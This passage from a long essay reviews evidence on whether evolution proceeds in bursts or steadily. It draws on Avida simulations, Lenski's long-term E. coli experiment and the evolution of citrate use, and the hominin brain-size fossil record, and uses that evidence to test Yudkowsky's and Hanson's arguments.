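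No single simpler operation was essential to evolving EQU. In 360 further populations, the experimenters withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, trying every such combination. EQU still evolved in 124 of them (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent when all nine operations earned rewards. Yudkowsky's chain from mind-reading to language to politics seems to depend on every link, whereas populations in Avida could reach EQU by many routes, as long as they had enough simple operations of some kind.

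This is a cascade, since earlier improvements made a later one reachable. It is weaker evidence for the burst, because the experiment measured whether EQU evolved, not whether each improvement arrived sooner than the last. More than half of the populations that could earn every reward had still not evolved EQU after nearly 16,000 generations, a count based on the ancestor's copying speed. The reward table also determined the size of the final jump, because harder operations earned exponentially more.

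### How much depends on the landscape

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had favoured their result by choosing a complex operation that could build on useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. This is a sound defence of natural selection, but the objection is stronger against any inference about jumps, because the experimenter's choice of fitness landscape largely determines whether jumps occur.

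Suppose fitness in the 30-bit example were the number of correct bits rather than completed blocks. A random string would start with about 15 wrong bits, and the same 250 strings with the same mutation rate would undergo about 19 improving flips in the first generation. Fitness would immediately begin to climb in small steps. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* treats the general case, in which each gene multiplies fitness by its own factor regardless of the others. Such a landscape is a single smooth hill, with no plateaus or valleys to delay a population.

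Plateaus also occur outside these simulations. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* finds large connected sets of equivalent variants in models of RNA, proteins, gene regulation and metabolism, and reports many nearly flat regions in experimentally measured landscapes. Real landscapes seem to be neither smooth nor random. Jumps may not require a plateau. In *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021) analysed large populations in which mutations are rare. These populations spend most of their time near saddle points, where some directions still lead uphill, and move on quickly once a helpful mutation takes over. On this account, pauses and rapid transitions are the normal course of adaptation.

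A pause under constant conditions does not have to end in a jump either. In *Innovation in viruses* (2024), 1,043 of 1,800 simulated histories best fitted a curve with one or more bursts, 253 fitted a smooth slowdown, and 504 showed no progress, all of them in runs with constant conditions. The bursts had both internal and external triggers.

The landscape also determines whether easy steps follow a hard one, as a 15-bit example from Crutchfield and van Nimwegen shows. The first five bits raise fitness if they are all ones or all zeros, and each setting leads to a different set of later steps. After all ones, the next step requires one of two settings of seven bits, which a random string has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. After all zeros, the three remaining steps involve three, three and four bits, with chances of 1 in 8, 1 in 8 and 1 in 16. Two populations could take equally difficult first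 steps, but one would then advance quickly while the other waited. Going back is very unlikely because it means losing fitness. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen left experiments to determine which of these layouts living things have.

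## The long-running E. coli experiment

The designers of the simulations kept search effort fixed, but they also chose the fitness landscape, whereas biochemistry sets the landscape for bacteria in a flask. On 24 February 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who later worked on the Avida study, founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. They have been evolving ever since and have passed 80,000 generations, according to the blog post *The Forever Experiment*.

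### A nearly constant search

Every day someone moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose. The cells multiply until the glucose runs out, then stop growing until the next transfer. Growing back 100-fold takes about 6.6 doublings, so 500 generations take 75 days. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. Frozen cells grow again when thawed, so researchers can put evolved bacteria and their ancestors in the same flask and see which multiply faster. They tell the two apart by a harmless genetic marker that changes the colour of the colonies.

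*From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) lists the questions behind the experiment, including whether improvement is always slow and gradual, or whether bursts and pauses occur even in a constant environment. *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1995) points out that even a near-perfect fossil bed could not easily answer this question, because a change in the surroundings would be hard to rule out.

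In the flasks, both parts of search effort stay roughly constant, because the amount of glucose limits the number of cells and the daily routine always favours the same traits. The bacteria reproduce asexually and take up no genes from outside, so every new variant comes from a mutation in the flask.

The largest exception is the mutation rate. Half of the populations evolved faulty DNA repair, which in several cases raised the rate roughly 100-fold, and some of these populations later evolved lower rates. Yet Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection* that the populations with high mutation rates gained fitness only slightly faster than the others. This broadly fits Yudkowsky's guess that a large increase in population size speeds up evolution only a little, although a higher mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations, while a larger population does not necessarily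 do so.

The bacteria have also changed their own environment. Cells growing on glucose release acetate, and in one population a lineage that uses acetate better has coexisted with one that uses glucose better for more than 40,000 generations. So although the medium is the same every morning, what the cells compete for later in the day can change.

### Steps in cell size and a smooth curve in fitness

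The bacteria grew larger as they evolved. In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that frequent sampling of one population revealed that its average cell size rose in steps. Millions of mutations must have occurred during the experiment, but very few greatly improved fitness. According to *Scientific American*, Lenski's group attributed each surge in size to one of these few mutations spreading through the population.

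A short calculation shows why this produces steps. Suppose one cell in a population of ten million mutates and its descendants multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest. The ratio of mutants to other cells then doubles every ten generations. The mutants take about 166 generations to reach 1 per cent of the population, and the average growth rate hardly changes in that time. They take only about 133 more to go from 1 per cent to 99. Someone who samples the population every 50 generations will see the average stay flat, climb for two or three samples, and then stay flat until another mutant spreads. If a new mutant spreads every 500 generations or so, someone who samples every 2,000 generations will see a steady rise.

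Critics of the cell-size result argued that Lenski's group had sampled too often, and that less frequent sampling would have shown gradual growth. They were probably right about that, but the finer record better shows how the change happened. Less frequent sampling would have hidden the series of jumps in cell size, whereas in the fossil record it can make slow change look like a jump.

Fitness itself rose in steps over the first 2,000 generations or so, when the successful mutations had large effects. Over tens of thousands of generations the steps merge into a smooth curve, which Michael Wiser and colleagues described in 2013 with a power law:

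fitness relative to the ancestor = (1 + *bt*)^*a*

Here *t* is the number of generations, and *a* and *b* are constants. The curve flattens but has no ceiling. It fits better than an equally simple curve with a ceiling, and when fitted only to the early data, it accurately predicts fitness many generations later.

By 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than its ancestor. Setting *a* at 0.095 and *b* at 0.005 reproduces this figure. On that curve, the first 5,000 generations add 36 percentage points of fitness and the last 5,000 add fewer than two. The gain per 5,000 generations therefore falls more than twentyfold, while effort stays about the same.

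Lenski gives two reasons for the shape of the curve. A beneficial mutation brings a smaller advantage to a cell that is already fit, and lineages carrying different beneficial mutations compete, so many good mutations die out. Steady search in these flasks has usually produced the diminishing returns that Hanson expected, with small jumps along the way, though one population also made a much larger jump.

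### Growth on citrate

Besides glucose, the medium contains citrate, which can also serve as food. The recipe dates from 1950, when its designers added a large amount of citrate because it made penicillin kill more bacteria in a laboratory procedure. Later researchers kept the recipe after they no longer needed the citrate. Each flask starts the day with about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to identify the species.

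Around generation 31,000, after about 15 years, a few cells in one population began to grow weakly on citrate. Cells that grew better on it had evolved by about generation 33,000 and soon dominated the population, which grew to several times its former size and turned the flask cloudy. The population's mutation rate was still normal when the trait appeared, so a higher mutation rate can't explain the timing. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* that none of the other 11 populations had evolved the trait even after 70,000 generations.

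The cloudy flask made the change look more abrupt than it was. The earliest citrate-using bacteria that researchers have recovered come from generation 31,500, so a weak ability to use citrate existed for at least 1,500 generations, or more than seven months, before the flask turned cloudy.

Zachary Blount, who studied the trait as a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, and his colleagues divide its evolution into three stages. In potentiation, earlier mutations make the trait more likely to evolve. In actualisation, a particular mutation creates the trait. In refinement, later mutations improve it.

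In *Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation in an Experimental E. coli Population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues traced the second stage by sequencing bacteria from different points in the population's history. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings in citrate, but the cell normally switches it on only when there is no oxygen. The bacteria didn't need a new gene, because a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

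The trait was weak at first because the protein expels a molecule of succinate, or something similar, for each citrate it takes in, so the cell loses four carbon atoms for every six it gains. A later mutation switched on another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the succinate back in. Cells with extra copies of the rearranged *citT* region also used citrate better.

When researchers put just the duplication and the *dctA* mutation into the ancestral strain, it could use all the citrate. The finished trait therefore works without preparatory mutations. If preparatory mutations mattered, they did so by helping the population reach the trait one mutation at a time.

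### Replaying the population's history

The wait might have been long because growth on citrate required an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or because it depended on mutations that had accumulated earlier. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. They ran replay experiments, looking for new citrate users among the descendants of cells frozen at different points in the original experiment. If only a rare mutation was missing, early and late cells should have given rise to citrate users equally often.

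Cells from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate more often. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that replays from 12 points in the population's history tested 40 trillion cells. Only a handful became citrate users, mostly from generation 27,000 or later. The pattern held in three separate sets of replays.

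No citrate users appeared among 17.4 trillion early cells, but by the statistical rule of three, such cells could still produce them at a rate of up to about one in six trillion. The replays show that the population's history changed the odds of evolving citrate use. They could not reveal which mutations were responsible, because citrate users were too rare even among the late cells.

### What prepared the way

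One preparatory mutation was an adaptation to acetate, the waste product of growth on glucose. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, studied the gene *gltA*, whose enzyme helps cells break down acetate. A mutation that made the enzyme more active had appeared by generation 25,000. It improved fitness by about 3.5 per cent in one strain from that time and had no measurable effect in another, but it helped both when the researchers added acetate to the medium. The mutation was harmful in the ancestor, so its benefit depended on earlier mutations.

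This mutation also passes the removal test for a cascade. When researchers removed it from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became very harmful. The mutation had spread because it helped cells use acetate, and it happened to suit cells that would soon import citrate.

Once cells could use citrate well, the same mutation reduced their fitness. At least eight further mutations in or beside *gltA* then became common at various times, and most disappeared within a few thousand generations. Those that Quandt and colleagues tested reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level. A preparatory mutation can therefore be essential when a new trait appears but harmful soon afterwards.

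In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) asked more directly what would have happened if the crucial mutation had occurred earlier. They inserted a switched-on copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into strains from many stages of the experiment, then grew each altered strain in competition with an otherwise identical one. They compared the benefit of the insertion with their estimates of the benefit of other successful mutations at the same point in the population's history.

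| Source of the strains | Effect of switching on *citT* on fitness | Prospects for a new citrate user |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early generations | +1.7% | Poor, because mutations that improved growth on glucose brought larger gains |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | Almost none, because selection would remove it |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | Poor, because any benefit was too small to compete |
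| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | Good, because few other mutations still brought as much |

The early benefit is uncertain. It was 1.0 per cent in the ancestor alone, close to the smallest difference such a test can detect, and the range for the whole early group is zero to 3.3 per cent. The harm in the middle period is much clearer. Switching on the gene reduced fitness in 11 of 23 evolved strains, by more than 20 per cent in five of them. Cells from two of the worst-affected strains took far longer to start growing after each transfer.

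The population did not move steadily closer to the new trait. The first step was probably open from the start, but easier gains on glucose crowded it out. Some of those gains then closed off that step, and later mutations, probably connected with acetate, reopened it. By then improvement on glucose had slowed so much that a 2 per cent advantage was enough for the new trait to survive until refinement could begin. The diminishing returns in the main fitness curve therefore helped make the large jump possible.

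The jump also brought feedback, because a population several times larger produces more mutations. But further progress on citrate was uneven. In 2020 Blount and colleagues described 12 populations of citrate users that had evolved for 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food. They grew better on citrate, but only two were clearly fitter than their ancestors in direct competition, and many cells died.

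### The dispute over the long wait

Other microbiologists think the delay had little to do with preparation. In 1982 Barry Hall had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in about two weeks, by accident, while trying to evolve growth on another compound. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) repeated this deliberately in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They gave the bacteria citrate as their only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and transferred the cells once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, the first after 12 generations, and refined versions within 100 generations.

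Some of these flasks held Lenski's own ancestral strain in medium with the same citrate concentration he used. Within nine weeks, 6 of the 12 had produced citrate users, though only weak ones. The same strain had produced none among 8.4 trillion cells in Blount's tests.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues attribute the difference to the daily routine. Cells with extra copies of *citT* have a small advantage after the glucose runs out, but within a day they are back in fresh glucose, where the extra DNA is a burden. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, add that large duplications are unstable. Typically, about one cell in a hundred loses its extra copy each generation, which would cancel a growth advantage of about 1.5 per cent. On this view, suitable variants appeared throughout the 15 years but kept disappearing before they could improve.

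Another objection concerns the choice of strain. Lenski used *E. coli* B, which has a broken gene in the system that switches on *dctA*. K-12, a more common laboratory strain, has a working version and can take back lost succinate without a further mutation. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that all 12 flasks would probably have evolved the trait quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. They put the chance of switching on *citT* at about one in 100,000 and the chance of the extra *dctA* mutation at one in a billion or less. Multiplying these gives roughly one in 100 trillion, and the experiment had produced about 100 trillion cells by the time the trait appeared. They conclude that no special history was necessary.

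Leon and colleagues, from the group of Lenski's longtime collaborator Jeffrey Barrick, reply that when cells without the trait can't grow for days or weeks, even very weak growth on citrate is an enormous advantage, whatever other mutations a cell carries. Side effects that would be fatal in daily competition hardly matter, and rival mutations that improve growth on glucose are of little use. These conditions would hide any effect of preparation. In Lenski's routine, by contrast, cells are without glucose for only 16 to 18 hours a day. Minnich and Hovde answer that strong and weak selection led to the same kinds of genetic change, which they consider the most important result of the two sets of experiments.

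But evolving the same trait doesn't show that each route to it was equally likely. The broken gene makes the trait rarer in Lenski's strain, but both early and late cells had that defect when the replays began, so it can't explain why the late cells evolved the trait more often. Minnich and Hovde's calculation also treats the two mutations as a single coincidence, without help from selection. In the actual population, weak citrate users had a small advantage and survived for at least 1,500 generations before strong ones took over.

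The critics have still changed the conclusion by showing that growth on citrate is not inherently difficult for *E. coli*, and that its rarity in the experiment depends heavily on the strain and on the daily transfers. Leon and colleagues' own results also weaken the original idea that early cells lacked something essential, since the first step seems to have been slightly beneficial initially. Part of the dispute is about the word "contingency", which, as *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes, can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. The critics have shown that the trait need not be unlikely, but the replays and the *gltA* mutation are evidence that it depended on earlier events under Lenski's routine.

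If Lenski's group is right, the experiment gives Yudkowsky's argument a real example of a cascade under nearly steady optimisation. Adaptation to acetate helped make growth on citrate beneficial, and growth on citrate made it useful to recover succinate. But the cascade was less orderly than Yudkowsky's staircase, because some improvements blocked the next step until others unblocked it.

Critics argue that citrate use took 31,000 generations to appear mostly because the experiment's routine, though steady, selected for it only weakly. Lengthening the interval between transfers from a day to a week removed most of the wait. If they are right, the preparatory stage explains little of the delay. A shorter cascade remains, because extra copies of *citT* give more chances for one to land beside a working switch, and the recovery of succinate helps with citrate only after *citT* is active.

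## The fossil record of human brain size

Brain size is the best-recorded trait in human evolution, because a skull preserves the volume of the brain it held. Over the past 3.2 million years, the human line has left roughly one measurable skull for every 550 generations, almost as often as Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of its bacteria. But each skull comes from a single individual, and many of the dates are uncertain by thousands of generations.

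To measure endocranial volume, researchers make a cast of the inside of the skull and measure how much water the cast displaces, or calculate the volume from a CT scan. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) report in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* that the two methods gave 870 and 959 millilitres for one skull from Java. They think damage to a skull usually causes more error than the choice of method.

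### From 350 to 1,500 millilitres

The averages below come from Tattersall and colleagues, who divide the fossils into more species than many researchers do.

| Species | Age (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5 to 4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
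| *Homo habilis* | Over 2 million to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Lake Turkana, Kenya) | About 1.6 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Late Pleistocene (last ice age) | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Today | 1,330 | Over 500 |

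Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml. Human brains today are about 3.3 times as large, rather less than Yudkowsky's figure of four. The earliest hominins had slightly smaller brains than chimpanzees, and brain size hardly grew in the first three million years. Most of the increase came in the last two million years, but brains have shrunk by about 11 per cent since the late Pleistocene. The increase did not occur in all hominins. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 512 ml, and *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia about 100,000 years ago, had a brain of 426 ml.

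The choice of scale affects how sudden the growth looks. Average brain size rose by 379 ml from *A. afarensis* to *H. ergaster* and by 674 ml from *H. ergaster* to Pleistocene *H. sapiens*, so the curve bends sharply upwards on a graph in millilitres. But the proportional increases are almost equal, at 85 and 82 per cent. Most researchers therefore work with logarithms, which give equal proportional changes equal weight.

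### Two rises and two level stretches

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) merged 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls with 98 different ages. He left out *H. naledi*, *H. floresiensis* and *Paranthropus*, a side branch of hominins with very large teeth and small brains. He grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins, which is about the precision of the dates, and smoothed the averages slightly. Brain size stayed roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago.

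Gingerich tested these phases by checking whether each possible run of five or more bins was more directional, or more static, than a random walk. All four phases passed, but their boundaries are vague. Some significantly directional runs begin as early as 2.3 million years ago, while some significantly static ones last until 1.7 million years ago. The final rise could have started at any time between 1.1 and 0.4 million years ago. The test probably also makes the results look more certain than they are. The series has only 28 bins with skulls, which make 378 pairs, and the method treats those pairs as independent although each bin appears in 27 of them.

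The results depend on the width of the time bins. With bins of 50,000 years, the two rises are indistinguishable from random walks. With bins of 200,000 years, the rises remain directional, but the level stretches are classed as random walks. Without bins, stasis dominates the series, and a single straight line fitted to all the skulls naturally shows a steady rise. Turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appear in most of these analyses, so they are more trustworthy than the labels "stasis" and "directional".

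The two rises together last about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. Even if all the growth happened in those periods, brains would have grown on average only 2.7 times as fast during them as over the whole record, which is a fairly mild change of pace.

### Why most steps cancel

Palaeontologists often measure rates of evolution in standard deviations per generation to compare different traits and animals. One standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent of the average, and Gingerich assumes a generation lasts 25 years. Over the long run, the 14 studies show a net rate of about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. Yet he estimates that the typical step from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, well over a thousand times larger.

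Both figures can be right, because a rate is the net change divided by the time, and changes in opposite directions cancel. If a population's average rises by 0.15 in one generation and falls by the same amount in the next, its rate is 0.15 over either generation alone and zero over both.

How quickly rates fall as the interval lengthens therefore indicates the pattern of change. If the interval becomes 100 times longer, steady directional change gives the same rate. A random walk gives a rate ten times lower, because its typical displacement grows only with the square root of time. Stasis gives a rate 100 times lower, because the displacement doesn't grow at all. In the unbinned brain series the rate falls about 27-fold, which is between a random walk and stasis.

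The combined series rises by 13.3 standard deviations over 127,600 generations. If every step had been 0.15 standard deviations upwards, the increase would have taken about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. If each step had been equally likely to go up or down, the population would typically have ended about 54 standard deviations from where it began, with a brain more than 200 times larger or smaller. The steps therefore cancelled out more than they typically would by chance, as they would if selection kept pulling brain size back towards a slowly moving value.

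The figure of 0.15 is less reliable than it looks. Nobody has measured hominin brains one generation apart, so Gingerich extrapolated from skulls separated by hundreds or thousands of generations. Two people from the same population typically differ by about one standard deviation without any evolution, and the series has fewer than three skulls for each age, so some of the apparent change must be ordinary variation between individuals. Sorting the skulls into bins lowers the estimated step to 0.009, and smoothing lowers it to 0.003.

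On the other hand, 0.15 is almost exactly the median of 814 rates from field studies of living populations. Step size measures only how far the average moves, so this match doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that selection worked at a constant rate throughout human evolution. Genetic drift, a run of bad years, or selection that favours large brains in one century and small ones in the next can all produce steps of this size, even in a population with no long-term trend. A single estimate for 3.2 million years also can't show whether selection for larger brains was stronger in one period than in another.

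Comparing rates over unequal intervals can produce an apparent jump where there is none. If the recent shrinkage of the human brain took 20,000 years, its rate would be 0.0015 standard deviations per generation, about 14 times the long-run rate of growth. But the line Gingerich fitted to the unbinned series gives a typical rate of 0.0013 for any interval of that length, which is nearly as fast.

### Growth within species and turnover between them

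Average hominin brain size can rise when large-brained species appear or small-brained ones die out, even if no species evolves a larger brain. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) separates these effects for fossils from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago.

Suppose two species are represented by the same number of skulls, with average brain volumes of 400 ml and 600 ml. By the next time bin, the smaller-brained species has vanished, the survivor averages 650 ml, and a new species with as many skulls as the survivor averages 850 ml. The overall average has risen by 250 ml, from 500 to 750 ml. Growth within the survivor accounts for 50 ml of this increase, the loss of the smaller-brained species for 100 ml, and the arrival of the new species for 100 ml.

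Du and colleagues grouped real fossils into 300,000-year bins and attributed 88 per cent of the increase in brain size to growth within lineages when they recognised few species, and 64 per cent when they recognised more. Species turnover mattered most between 2.3 and 1.7 million years ago, when *Homo* appeared and southern African australopiths disappeared, and again between 1.4 and 1.1 million years ago, after the eastern African *Paranthropus* had gone. Average brain size across all hominins rose from each bin to the next, and a gradual trend fitted it by far the best of six models.

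The second of those turnover periods falls inside the level stretch that Gingerich found between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago. He excluded *Paranthropus*, so its disappearance could not raise his average. This at least partly explains why the same few hundred thousand years can look flat in his study and rising in the other.

Tattersall and colleagues think brain size increased mainly when new species appeared, and disagree that most of the growth happened within species. African skulls from about 2.0 to 0.9 million years ago show no consistent increase. Brain volume is 804 and 848 ml in two skulls from around 1.6 million years ago, 1,067 ml in one from 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago, 995 ml in each of two from about a million years ago, and 700 to 800 ml in one from 900,000 years ago. *H. heidelbergensis* then appears by 600,000 years ago with an average of 1,227 ml.

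The clearest growth within a species is in Java, where average brain volume rises from 917 ml in skulls more than a million years old to 1,148 ml in skulls from Ngandong, about 110,000 years old. But Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the Ngandong people were a separate species, in which case the skulls don't show a clear trend within one species. Dividing a lineage into species can make steady growth look like a jump. If brain volume in a lineage grows steadily from 900 to 1,200 ml and researchers split the lineage halfway, one species will average 975 ml and the other 1,125 ml.

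Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to reduce this dependence on any one classification. They used 285 skulls and ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the hominin family tree, paired with 1,000 datasets that varied the uncertain dates, body masses and species labels. They counted an effect as real only if it was statistically significant in at least 95 per cent of the runs. They split each skull's age into two parts, the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. This let them test separately whether later species had larger brains and whether later members of the same species did.

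Once body mass was taken into account, only the growth in brain size within species was significant. Differences between species followed body size. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size either, contrary to the idea that growth was concentrated in the origin of new species.

Brain size also grew faster within later species. The slope is shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *H. heidelbergensis* and *H. sapiens*, and steepest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues conclude that no single, constant pressure drove the increase, and suggest feedback between brain size and something like culture or language. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) had also found directional and accelerating growth after allowing for body mass, but it used one average for each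 hominin species and so could not measure growth within species.

Faster growth in brain size does not prove that selection became stronger, because the same selection could have begun to produce larger gains. Some of the acceleration might also be an artefact of measurement, since rates measured over shorter intervals tend to be higher. *A. afarensis* lasted about 900,000 years, and the Neanderthals perhaps 135,000. The fossils are therefore good evidence that brain size did not grow at a constant rate, but much weaker evidence that the strength of selection changed.

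### How much selection the growth required

Du and colleagues also calculated how fast brains should grow if selection of ordinary strength favoured larger ones all the time. The proportional change after *t* generations is

(1 + *eβ*)^*t*

where *β* is the strength of selection and *e* measures how readily the trait responds to it. They took 0.28 for *β*, the median in field studies that allow for selection on related traits, and 0.00006 for *e*, an estimate from living people. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations of 27 years, brain volume should then grow by a factor of 1.2.

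Growth within lineages was slower than this in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. To match the average, selection would have to be half as strong, which gives a factor of about 1.1. Field studies can't reliably distinguish selection that weak from none, so Du and colleagues think ordinary selection was interrupted by periods of stasis or drift too short to see in the fossils.

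That is plausible, but the calculation does not require it. Continuous selection at half the usual strength would produce the same total change as selection at the usual strength acting half the time. The estimate of *β* is a median across many traits in other species, and the value for brain size could easily differ from it by a factor of two. Either way, the selection needed was small. Even at the full strength they assumed, it would move average brain size by about 0.00017 standard deviations per generation, roughly 1/900 of Gingerich's unbinned estimate of a typical step.

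### A case against any direction

The strongest recent challenge to directional selection comes from Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*. They recorded the positions of fixed points on the outside of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. They sorted the skulls into eight groups, from early *Homo* to living people, and tested the lines of descent leading to *H. sapiens* and to Neanderthals separately.

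The main change in the shape of the braincase was that it became taller and broader. In both the *H. sapiens* and Neanderthal lines, an unbiased random walk received more than 90 per cent of the statistical support as a model of this change, and directional change received under 4 per cent. For the overall size of the braincase, stasis fitted best in the *H. sapiens* line, and a stricter form of stasis fitted best in the Neanderthal line.

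A model of stasis can fit the data best even though brain size clearly increased from early *Homo* to *H. heidelbergensis*. Size fell again in *H. sapiens*, and a handful of averages that rise and then fall can look like scatter around a fixed value. Hubbe and Harvati do not dispute the increase, but they argue that nothing in it requires a constant directional pressure. They suggest that constraints on brain size may have loosened at certain times.

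Having only six groups in the *H. sapiens* line and five in the other limits what this method can show. Directional change needs one more parameter than an unbiased random walk, and the comparison penalises extra parameters. Under the form of the penalty that Hunt recommends in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, a directional model of the five steps between six groups must make the data about 28 times as probable as an unbiased walk does just to score equally well. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that, without the penalty, directional change would have fitted better for the aspects of shape that show the clearest trends.

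The results also depend on how the fossils are grouped. Removing early *Homo*, which consists of just two skulls, or merging early and late Neanderthals made punctuated equilibrium and evolution towards an optimum the best models for the Neanderthal line. The *H. sapiens* line was less sensitive to such changes. A result that depends on two skulls is a poor reason to reject a trend that appears in hundreds of endocranial volumes, but it does show that little can be proved about selection from a short series.

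By contrast, Gómez-Robles, Drennan and colleagues (2025) compared humans with living apes in *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes*, and estimated that the human skull changed shape about twice as much as it would have if all apes had evolved neutrally at the same rate. The two results are compatible because this estimate averages over the whole human branch since the split from chimpanzees. Selection could have acted strongly at times without pushing steadily in one direction within *Homo*.

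### Different measurements, different answers

| Study | Trait | Division of the fossils | Best-supported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gingerich | Absolute brain volume | One broad lineage, 100,000-year bins | Two rises separated by stasis |
| Du and colleagues | Absolute brain volume | All hominins, 200,000-year bins for the trend | Gradual increase |
| Püschel and colleagues | Brain volume, allowing for body mass | Individual skulls within species, over 1,000 family trees | Growth within species, faster later |
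| Tattersall and colleagues | Absolute brain volume | Many species, judged without a statistical model | Irregular growth, mostly with new species |
| Hubbe and Harvati | Outer shape and size of the skull | Eight groups in two lines | Random walk or stasis |

Brain growth appears to come later once body size is taken into account. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, average brain volume rises by 59 per cent from *H. habilis* to *H. erectus* (609 to 969 ml), but female body mass rises by 78 per cent (32 to 57 kilograms). Larger primates normally have larger brains, so much of this first increase may have accompanied larger bodies. *H. sapiens* has the same body mass as *H. erectus* in these data but a brain about 50 per cent larger, so body size explains none of the later increase.

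This would make growth look more concentrated in recent species when researchers allow for body mass, as Püschel's group and Miller's both did. But the correction introduces its own errors. The *H. habilis* figure is based on two estimates of body mass, and the *H. erectus* figure on four. Du and colleagues used absolute volume for this reason.

### How unusual a long trend is

Directional change was the best fit for at most 13 per cent of the fossil series in Hunt's survey, so a directional trend in brain size would be unusual but not unique. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that researchers have tended to study lineages in which they already suspected gradual change, so even that share may be too high. The same bias applies to the human brain, which attracts attention because it grew.

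The duration of the increase in hominin brain size is much more unusual. Hunt concluded that directional change is either rare or too brief for fossils to record, which in most rocks means less than about 10,000 years. Ben-Dor and Barkai count roughly two million years of directional change in hominins, about 200 times that limit. Even Gingerich's two rises, taken separately, lasted about 50 and 70 times that limit.

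The comparison is imperfect. Only 40 of Hunt's 251 series came from mammals, and more than half came from microscopic fossils. His series also follow single lineages, whereas most studies of the hominin brain string several species together, so the disappearance of small-brained species can lengthen the trend. But if most of the growth took place within lineages, as Du's and Püschel's groups found, those disappearances can't explain all of it. Alternation between stasis and directional change is less remarkable, since *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that fossil lineages switch between patterns.

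### Which jumps the fossils allow

The fossils rule out a single leap from an ape-sized brain to a human one, because skulls of intermediate size span more than a million years. Gingerich's series has level stretches, but the rises between them each lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The growth looks abrupt on a timeline covering seven million years but spread out at finer resolution.

A smaller leap remains possible at the arrival of *H. heidelbergensis*, though it may not have required unusually fast evolution. If its ancestors had brains of 995 ml, like the African skulls from a million years ago, ordinary selection at the strength Du's group assumed would take about 340,000 years to reach 1,227 ml, and the fossil dates allow about 400,000. If the ancestors' brains were closer to 750 ml, like the skull from 900,000 years ago, selection would have had to be about two and a half times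 as strong. There are still too few skulls from the time to choose between these starting points.

Much shorter bursts could go undetected in the record. Hominin dates typically have an error of 5 to 8 per cent, which for a skull two million years old is 100,000 to 160,000 years. The 9,000-year burst in the worked example of a cascade would usually fall inside one of Gingerich's bins. A series of such bursts, separated by long waits, could produce the same averages as slow, continuous growth.

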